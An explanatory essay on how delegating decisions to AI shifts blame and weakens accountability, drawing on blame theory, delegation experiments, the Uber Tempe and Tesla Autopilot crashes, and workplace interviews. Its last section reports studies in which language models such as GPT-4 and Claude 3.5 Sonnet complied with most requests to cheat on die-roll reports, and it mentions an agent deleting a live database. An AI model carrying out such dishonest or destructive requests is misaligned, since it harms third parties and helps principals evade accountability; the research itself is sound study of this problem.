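# How delegating actions to AI shifts perceived responsibility and public accountability

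## How blame and accountability restrain harmful action

Delegation means handing a task or decision to another person or a machine, with some freedom over how to do it. The principal is the person, company or state on whose behalf the other acts, such as a landlord who hires a firm to evict a tenant or a ministry that passes benefit claims to a contractor. More and more of this work now goes to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal without instructions for each step. When one of those actions harms somebody, people have to decide whom to blame, and they may not blame those who could have prevented the harm. This matters beyond the single case because the expectation of blame helps keep powerful people and organisations from doing harm.

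### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

Suppose a delivery company's van hits a cyclist because the brakes failed. The driver caused the collision, but she may not be to blame. Blame is the judgment that someone did wrong and deserves criticism or punishment. If the driver had no way of knowing about the brakes, she did nothing wrong, but a manager who put off the service to save money did. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it, and the company may be liable even if no court ever finds out which manager put off the service. The company is also accountable if a body such as a transport authority can make it explain itself and can take away its licence when the explanation is poor.

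"Accountability" is the loosest of these words in ordinary use. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences must be possible, but the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot force an agency to change anything, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. Publishing data is not enough, since there may be no forum that examines it.

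In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to officials, and each must answer to those who delegated to them. By the time a policy takes effect, so many people have worked on it that an outsider can hardly tell who contributed what, which political scientists call the problem of many hands. Bovens lists four ways around it. Those holding an organisation to account can treat it as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everything, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each official by his or her own contribution. Judging individuals is the fairest but requires the most evidence. If a court treats the organisation as one actor, it doesn't have to find a guilty official, but at the time of Bovens's article most European countries shielded the organs of the state from criminal liability.

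### How people arrive at blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) describe blame as a series of judgments that branches on intent. An observer notices that an event has broken a norm and asks whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, the observer may feel angry, sad or worried, but has no one to blame. If somebody did, the observer asks whether they meant to. If the act was deliberate, blame depends on the person's reasons, and is greatest when those reasons don't justify the act. If it was unintended, blame depends on whether the person had a duty to prevent the event and was able to. The van driver escapes blame because they were unable to prevent what happened, while the manager had both the duty and the ability.

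Delegation tends to move a principal from one branch of this path to the other. A factory owner who tips waste into a river has to give reasons for it. If he instead hires a haulier who tips it into the river, he can say that he didn't intend this. His critics must then show that he should and could have checked, which is harder to establish. This protects an owner who privately hoped for the cheap solution as much as one who was merely careless.

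Critics are expected to give grounds for blame. Malle and colleagues observe that people may call an act wrong without being able to say why, but that it is socially unacceptable to say a man deserves blame and offer no reason. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* explains that communities set standards of evidence because accusations can harm the critic, the accused and the community. Anger doesn't require grounds, since people can be angry at bad weather, or at someone without knowing why. A survey that finds less anger has therefore not necessarily found less blame.

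The order of the steps in the path model is open to dispute. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman argues that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other as people imagine how things might have gone otherwise. If so, someone who already distrusts a company may also see its part in an accident as larger. The path model is still a useful list of what a principal can deny: causing the harm, intending it, having a duty to prevent it, or being able to prevent it.

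### From harm to restraint

Political feedback is the process by which a harm gives the decision-maker a reason to stop. People learn of the harm, someone traces it to a decision-maker, and people get angry. Their anger makes the decision-maker lose something, perhaps votes, customers, money or a job. Next time, that decision-maker, or another in the same position, expects a similar loss and acts differently.

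Any of these five links can fail while the others hold. Tracing can go wrong in a particularly misleading way when the blame falls on an operator who had little control over the system, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." People are angry and the operator is punished, but the principal has no more reason to change than before. Holding someone responsible also does not always lead to a sanction. *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes* treats the two as separate steps in a survey experiment, a study that randomly gives people different versions of a story and compares their answers. The 2,277 participants, in Germany, held the units that ran a local service highly responsible whether it got better or worse. They held mayors less responsible than the units, but more responsible when the service improved than when it got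 worse, so a mayor gets some of the credit and avoids much of the blame.

Blame and accountability restrain harmful action when people anticipate them. This anticipation is the hardest part of the process to observe because, when it works, the harmful act doesn't happen. Bovens considers it part of the purpose of accountability, noting that many actors foresee a forum's negative judgment and adjust their policies beforehand.

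Two other restraints work without blame. One is the principal's own losses. A state that sends soldiers may lose them, and a company that cheats its suppliers may find that no one will supply it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, writes that militaries are interested in uncrewed combat aircraft mainly because they avoid the political damage of friendly casualties and should be much cheaper than piloted aircraft. Both advantages reduce what the principal stands to lose. The other restraint is refusal by the people the principal asks to act.

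Some invented numbers show how these fit together. An act would gain its principal 30. If the public traces the harm to the principal, the sanction is 100. The harm becomes known half the time, and once it is known, people trace it to the principal 80% of the time. The expected cost is the product of the three:

0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40

That exceeds the gain, so the principal can expect to lose by acting. Suppose the principal instead delegates in a way that obscures its role, so that people trace the harm to it only 40% of the time. The expected sanction falls to 20, which is less than the gain, even though the harm and the sanction itself are unchanged. Deterring the act again would require a sanction above 150 or a more than 75% chance that the harm becomes known.

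Weaker anger can reduce deterrence as much as weaker tracing. If people still trace the harm 80% of the time but are only half as severe, the sanction falls to 50 and its expected value is again 20. If the act also caused the principal losses of 15, in casualties or lost business, its net gain would be 15 and an expected sanction of 20 would still deter it. Refusal reduces the number of acts completed without changing the calculation for each one. The calculation assumes that the principal knows the odds and weighs them coolly, which real ministers and managers often do not do, but it shows that a fairly modest drop in tracing can be enough to change a decision.

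### Delegation as a shield before AI

Leaders delegated to avoid blame long before computers. In the sixteenth century, Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and grant favours themselves. Economists usually explain delegation by skill, information or lack of time, but Mitchell (2021) argues in *Principals, agents and passing the buck* that leaders also delegate to manage blame. In *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood distinguishes presentation (spin), agency and policy strategies for avoiding blame. The agency strategy means arranging formal responsibilities so that somebody else holds the post that attracts criticism. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) separate blame avoidance before an event from blame avoidance after it, and setting up an arm's-length agency is an example of the first.

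Hood sees some good in this. Blaming can help establish who is responsible, and a *Book Review* of his work reports that a reorganisation that deflects blame may also make the organisation work better. This makes motives hard to judge in real cases. A hospital that brings in an outside manager, for example, may want expertise, a scapegoat, or both.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) designed a laboratory experiment to remove every motive for delegating except avoiding blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points to divide. Player A could choose a fair split, with 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to A and player B and 1 point to each of two receivers. A could also make B choose. B had no special knowledge or skill, and wanted the same thing A did. Afterwards, one randomly selected receiver could give up a point to take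 up to seven from the other players. Both receivers had to say in advance what they would do in every possible situation. In another version, A could delegate to a die, which everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40% of the time.

These are the average numbers of points that receivers took after an unfair split:

| Who chose the unfair split | From A | From B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, who could have delegated to B | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
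| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| A, who could have delegated to the die | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

A avoided more than two thirds of the punishment by passing the choice to B. When receivers could not punish, 17% of players in role A delegated; when they could, 56% did. Delegating also earned A the most, with an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a ten-round version, receivers did not learn to punish A more, and delegation rose from 53% of cases in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

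Bartling and Fischbacher also offer a rule that predicts whom receivers punish. It defines a player's responsibility as the player's share of the increase in the probability of the unfair outcome. In the main version, the chance of an unfair split was about 39% before anyone moved. It rose to 40% once A had delegated, because Bs chose unfairly 40% of the time, and to 100% once B had chosen unfairly, so B caused nearly all of the increase. The rule explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure based on outcomes alone and 29% for one based on intentions. However, it underpredicts how much receivers punished A. The experimenters asked 32 people outside the game to guess how the players had chosen. Based on those guesses, the rule assigns A 2% of the responsibility, but A received a quarter of the punishment. Some receivers evidently thought that A could have been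 fair and chose not to be.

The totals in the right-hand column are the most relevant to machines. Delegating to a person shifted punishment from A to B without reducing the total, and Bs, who could lose points, chose the fair split 60% of the time. As a result, the threat of punishment restrained the group about as well when A could delegate (61% of outcomes were fair) as when A could not (63%). With the die, there was nobody else to punish. Receivers directed most of their punishment at A, but they took significantly less from A than when A had chosen unfairly in person, and total punishment fell by about a quarter. A die is a poor model of an AI system because it doesn't pursue a goal or appear to make decisions, and the students were dividing a few francs, which is far less serious than a death. Still, the experiment gives a reason to expect that a delegate nobody can punish will weaken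 restraint more than a human one.

Surveys about real services support the idea that delegation can protect politicians from blame, but their results differ on which kind does. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 citizens about street maintenance and varied what they read about who managed the failing service. People blamed politicians less when a unit inside government ran the service than when the politicians managed it themselves, but contracting it out to a private firm did not reduce blame. Walker, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 3,600 people in a Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. Their paper, *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, found that contracting out did help politicians avoid blame. The protection therefore seems real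 but dependent on place and circumstances, and these results alone don't show what happens when a government buys a decision system from a software company.

### The responsibility gap

In all these cases, responsibility can be traced to a person. But some philosophers hold that when a sufficiently independent machine causes harm, no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. They call this a responsibility gap.

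The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which argues that we can justly hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. Instructions, whether written or understood, let the user of an ordinary machine meet these conditions. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible because you knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns in use fits neither case because it changes its own behaviour after leaving the factory, partly by making errors. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting and his firm loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator ordered it. Matthias concludes that, since society will not give up such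 machines, it must either punish people for what they could not control or find a new way of assigning responsibility.

Sparrow applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned buyers of this risk, and a system that learns will make choices they did not foresee. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The machine cannot properly be punished unless it can suffer in a way that moves us, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will. He compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to bear the guilt themselves. Since somebody must be answerable for deaths in a just war, he concludes that using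 such weapons would be wrong.

The commander could be held responsible for deciding to use the weapon. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that a shell may land in the wrong place and is responsible if it does. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon chooses its own targets, but he struggles to explain what choosing involves beyond unpredictability and concedes that the point "must remain somewhat mysterious". The distinction matters because if the weapon is only unpredictable, its commander is responsible in the same way as the artillery officer. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can determine who is responsible even for autonomous weapons.

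Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, make a similar case about today's AI agents. Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step, but philosophers in Kant's tradition use the word for the capacity to set moral rules for oneself, which no current system has. Confusing the two meanings makes it sound as if the software made the decision, when people chose its training, its permissions and where to deploy it. For example, an agent can delete a company's live database only if somebody has given it access.

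The path model leads to much the same conclusion. Nobody intended the deletion, so blame depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Withholding the access would have prevented it, and nobody needed to predict the agent's exact behaviour to do that. This reply is strong where the danger was foreseeable and the precaution easy. It is weaker for Matthias's lift, whose maker may have taken every reasonable care, so it may be fair to conclude that no individual is to blame.

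Victims can still be compensated when nobody is to blame. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, and courts can hold a company liable without finding a guilty employee. But if insurance costs the principal very little, it compensates the victim without discouraging further harm. The replies also do not guarantee that existing law will hold the right people responsible. Medsker and Virmani insist that humans made the decisions, but they still see a vacuum, because many parties contribute to what an agent does, it acts faster than people can intervene, and lawmakers wrote the rules for human decisions made one after another. The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Medsker and Virmani expect no meaningful enforcement of its AI Act before 2027 or 2028.

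## Crashes of automated aircraft and cars

Although philosophers worry that a machine may cause harm and leave nobody to blame, people usually find someone to blame after accidents with automated systems, often whoever was nearest the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. She developed the idea from two accidents that predate today's AI, in which automation did most of the work while a few people supervised it.

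### A reactor and an airliner

On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off water that helped cool the reactor. The automatic system shut the reactor down and started backup pumps, as designed. But somebody had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, which blocked the backup water, and nothing in the control room showed that it was closed. A relief valve that had opened to release pressure also jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The operators had to infer the amount of cooling water from the level in a tank. Because the tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

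Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish notes that early coverage relied on press releases from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. A presidential commission later found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". It meant failures by the plant's managers and the regulator as well as the operators, but popular accounts kept blaming mainly the operators. The managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting the reactor down, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

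Elish's other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a speed reading, the autopilot switched off and the flight computers stopped preventing manoeuvres that could make the plane stall. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the two junior pilots pulled it up. Neither pilot's control stick showed what the other was doing, and at one point they were pushing in opposite directions. The angle of the wings to the air became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again.

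French investigators listed the sensors, the cockpit feedback, the crew's training and the crew's actions among the causes. American news outlets led with the pilots' role. CNN didn't mention until the second half of its story that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information and time to recover. However, the junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring aircraft that largely flew themselves, so they had little practice at taking over from the automation.

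She also finds that American aviation rules assign blame before anything goes wrong. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and a federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. If the handover fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be at fault under these rules.

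The rules are Elish's strongest evidence because anyone can check them and they apply to every flight. The rest comes from a close reading of a few accidents, which can show how operators come to be blamed but not how often. She chose cases that fit her idea, quoted a handful of headlines instead of counting coverage, and did not measure what readers believed. Whether the blame was misplaced also depends on how much control the operator had, and one could argue that trained pilots should have recognised a stall.

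Elish also discusses the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. In this case, the lawsuits and press coverage focused on the manufacturer and its software rather than on the technicians who operated the machine. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already implicated the manufacturer. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it.

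Blaming an operator does not always protect the industry. The Three Mile Island accident profoundly affected American nuclear power, even though much of the coverage focused on human error. Elish's concept describes who takes the blame, but a principal that avoids most of the blame can still suffer large losses.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, employed by Uber to monitor the road and the software and to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

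The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then several more times as one or the other, and finally as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane when she was walking into the car's path.

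The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, and the driver got no alert when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian. Uber had designed the car to sound a warning and slow gradually in that situation, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Elish cites a report that the factory system would probably have stopped the car in time.

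Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it, so she missed almost all the time the car was tracking Herzberg. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Under the path model of blame, Vasquez had the duty and the ability to prevent the death.

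But her inattention was also predictable. Investigators called it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that nearly always works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone. The company had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings.

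The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. News outlets emphasized different findings. AZPM, an Arizona public broadcaster, put the distracted driver in its headline, while METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) emphasized the company's role.

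Only the safety driver, Vasquez, was prosecuted. Tempe's police chief said soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault, and a county prosecutor later cleared the company of criminal charges, as Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) note. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury decided how much of the fault was the company's.

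Vasquez is therefore only partly a moral crumple zone. She chose to watch television and deserved some of the blame. Her case fits Elish's account because the people who removed the second operator, disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and left the recordings unwatched also had a good deal of control over the risk, yet none of them faced a criminal court.

Uber faced other consequences. Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests within days, and in 2020 Uber sold its self-driving division. Before the sale, it put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake hard even when it could not avoid a crash. The crash caused the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, and AZPM reports that it forced other companies to slow down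 too. Publicity and lost business put pressure on Uber even though its employee received the criminal penalty. When the board reported, 20 months after the crash, Arizona still did not require companies to apply for permission and show a safety plan before testing.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided the fault for a fatal crash between the driver and the manufacturer, Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

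Tesla blamed the crash on a reckless driver who had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. The company had warned drivers for years. Elish quotes Elon Musk telling them in 2015 that they must keep their hands on the wheel and could not yet "abdicate responsibility". The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let people use it on roads it was not designed for.

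On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the victims' losses, at $129 million. Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, describes the verdict as the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

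The punitive award matters most for deterrence. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. If Tesla had owed only the compensatory damages, going to trial would have cost it less than settling, excluding legal fees and interest.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) summarises one of the briefs supporting Tesla. The brief argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and points out that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business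 lobby, wants the court to throw out the whole verdict, and lists the appeal as pending.

A Florida state senator proposed a bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that the bill died in committee in March 2026 but could return. A large sanction can lead to efforts to weaken future sanctions as well as to safer cars.

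In both Tempe and Key Largo, a phone distracted a driver who was supposed to be supervising an automated system, and the car failed to stop. The criminal case in Arizona concerned only Vasquez, whereas the civil jury in Florida could divide the blame by percentage. The Florida jurors still assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla. Six years after the crash, they saw internal Tesla evidence and heard how the company had marketed Autopilot. This fits Elish's observation about the Therac-25 that a manufacturer is more exposed to blame once people have had time to investigate. However, this is one verdict, and the appeal court may still reduce or reverse it.

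### Experiments on blame for crashes

Real crashes differ in too many ways to show whether people treat human and machine drivers differently. Awad and colleagues tested this directly in five studies. They were partly responding to coverage of the first fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016, when rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators later found no evidence of this.

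Participants read about imaginary cars that killed a pedestrian. In the cars with shared control, one driver drove while a second monitored and could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the driver who made the mistake, whether human or machine.

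In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, as in Tempe. Both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more. The table shows the difference on a 100-point scale. In the first three studies, the scores combine ratings of blame and of how much each driver caused the death.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
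|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A story in which the car must hit one person or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The machine consistently scored lower than the human, but the gap was smallest in the best sample, at about 66 against 68.5. Awad and colleagues predict that juries will be too lenient towards manufacturers in crashes like these and that the public will not press for regulation. They compare this with the years before the 1960s, when American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people blamed crashes on bad driving. A difference of 2.6 points is weak support for such a broad prediction. The participants also read a short text alone, without the lawyers,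 evidence or discussion of a trial.

In study 2 of the same research, participants gave a machine driving alone a blame score of 75.6 when it failed to avoid the pedestrian. The machine's score fell to 59.5 when a human was supposed to be supervising it, and to 48.5 when a human was driving and the machine was supervising. Splitting the blame between two drivers does not fully explain the drop, because in study 1 the machine scored 68 when the other driver was also a machine and between 53 and 57 when the other driver was human. Putting a person in the car can therefore reduce the blame on the manufacturer even if the software makes the same mistake. These figures come from people recruited online, and the representative survey did not repeat the comparison.

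In apparent contrast, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that participants blamed automated cars slightly more than human drivers. The two studies had 198 and 317 participants, and each person read several stories about crashes that were all caused by a human or all caused by a machine. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the situation. In the second study, blame averaged about 73 points out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. The evidence that machines received more blame was inconclusive for the simple situations in that study.

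Franklin and colleagues asked whether people blame a machine more than they would blame a human who made the same mistake alone, whereas Awad and colleagues asked how people judge a human and a machine that both made mistakes in the same crash. People could hold machines to a higher standard and still think that a human who was there to prevent the crash deserves more of the blame. Franklin and colleagues consider a higher standard a possible explanation for their result, since their participants expected machines to make more mistakes, but they did not test it.

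This suggests that carmakers risk the most blame when nobody is supervising the car. They can't then point to the customer, as they could if the system needed constant supervision. In the experiments by Awad and colleagues, participants gave the car and its manufacturer similar ratings, so blaming the machine may largely be a way of blaming the manufacturer. Neither team measured whether people would act on that blame, such as by awarding damages or refusing to buy the car.

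### Office workers who answer for AI

Many workplaces now have someone in a position like the safety driver's, though the harm is usually a refused loan or a bad shift, not a death. Some management experts advise companies to formalize this position by naming a human owner for each AI agent. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), on the blog SmarterArticles, describes a September 2026 article in *MIT Sloan Management Review* by Elizabeth Renieris and colleagues. They recommend naming a person accountable for every decision, because courts and regulators will want somebody to hold responsible, and extending responsibility to the developers and the company using the agent. Naming a person is much easier than extending responsibility, so a company may do only the first.

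In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about systems they used regularly. Six were doctors whose software flagged problems on scans or suggested diagnoses. The doctors could overrule the software, and they still made the decision and were accountable for it.

The five finance workers, by contrast, had to tell customers whether software had approved or refused their loans. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. Another had seen two friends in similar situations apply and only one get approved, and could only say that he didn't know why. Two branch managers thought the software had missed important context in cases where bankruptcy followed medical costs or natural disasters, but the system gave them little opportunity to add that context or change the result. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority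 asymmetry" for this mismatch, in which workers still have to answer for decisions that software now makes.

The other five worked with software that set schedules, allocated resources or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow. In these settings, people had to explain themselves when they disagreed with the software. A recruiting director said that, once the software had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

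The interviews show how an organisation can separate the duty to answer for a decision from the power to change it, which is the condition under which Elish expects crumple zones to form. They do not prove that the workers took blame that belonged to someone else. The researchers did not interview customers or the executives who bought the systems, and did not follow any case in which serious harm led to a complaint or a punishment. The 16 workers were also not formal owners of AI agents, and most used narrower systems for lending, medicine or scheduling.

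The employee whom customers can reach most easily is often the one least able to explain the decision. A refused borrower who complains to the banker may never reach whoever chose the software or set its lending rules, and the banker has few ways to pass the complaint on. Employees can restrain a company by refusing to carry out a bad decision, but the recruiting director's experience suggests that they are less likely to refuse if they have to explain overruling the software but not following it. Naming an owner for the agent would help only if that person could see why it acted and could stop it without having to justify every intervention.

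## Cheating by delegation

Many people dislike thinking of themselves as cheats, and this restrains them even when they are unlikely to be blamed or punished. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments to test whether handing a task to a machine weakens that restraint. The experiments used two games in which lying pays.

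### The die-roll experiments

In the first game, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in US cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The payment rules did not penalise false reports. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research found that cheating in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

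The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those with a program instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, so to cheat they had to tell the program to report a 1 as a 6, for example. Others trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports: truthful, inflated for some rolls, or all sixes. Each set showed ten rolls but only five reports, to imitate a programmer who looks at only part of the data. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

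| How people reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Writing rules | Every rule gave the true number | About 75% |
| Choosing training data | Picking the truthful examples | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | Turning the dial fully to accuracy | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicitly each method made people state the lie. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has spelled it out, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a wish for more money and left the program to work out how to get it. The second person can cheat without telling the machine to, which makes it easier for them to keep thinking of themselves as honest.

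Vagueness can't explain all of the cheating, though. Honesty was about 20 points lower when people wrote a rule than when they typed the numbers themselves, even though writing a rule is at least as explicit as typing a false number. The researchers had not predicted this drop. People may find it easier to decide on a lie once, in advance, than to enter false numbers while the true ones are on the screen. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of using a machine.

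The 15% figure also depends on strict scoring. Anyone who moved the dial one notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat, and some of them may not have known what that setting would do. But *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, puts the share who cheated fully at between a third and a half. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

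In a second study of 801 people, those offered a program could decline to use it. About half delegated whichever method they were offered, although the researchers had expected more to do so with the dial or the training data, which offered better cover. Those who delegated were honest roughly as often as in the first study. People used the cover when they had it but did not seek it out. By contrast, the threat of punishment greatly increased delegation in Bartling and Fischbacher's game. Avoiding other people's anger may be a stronger reason to delegate than avoiding guilt.

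Companies often give software a goal and leave the method open. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing program marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". In 2024 the US Justice Department sued its maker, RealPage, over alleged price-fixing. A landlord who uses such a program can benefit from coordinated rents without speaking to a competitor.

### Asking a person or a chatbot to cheat

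The dial has no real equivalent among human agents, so the first two studies can't show whether people ask more of machines than of other people. In the third study, 390 participants wrote one set of instructions for a person and one for a chatbot, using ordinary language and being as vague as they liked. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who asked the agent to do the right thing but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

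Participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, while independent readers judged that 40% did. By either measure, people did not request significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the person. People therefore seem about as willing to ask a human to cheat as to ask a machine when the method of instruction is the same.

The human and AI agents differed far more. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, a language model of the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The people could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted, so refusing was likely to cost them money. When principals wanted full cheating (one wrote "please cheat for the maximum"), 42% of the people complied, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for machines and GPT-4 received those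 meant for people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

Replacing human agents with GPT-4 would therefore more than double the number of these requests that succeed, even if the requests were no worse than before. The total could rise further if people delegate more often because AI makes it easier. Köbis and colleagues are concerned about both effects.

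They repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Underreporting therefore took money from a charity that most of them supported. On average, the 695 principals wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and readers who compared the instructions did not notice it.

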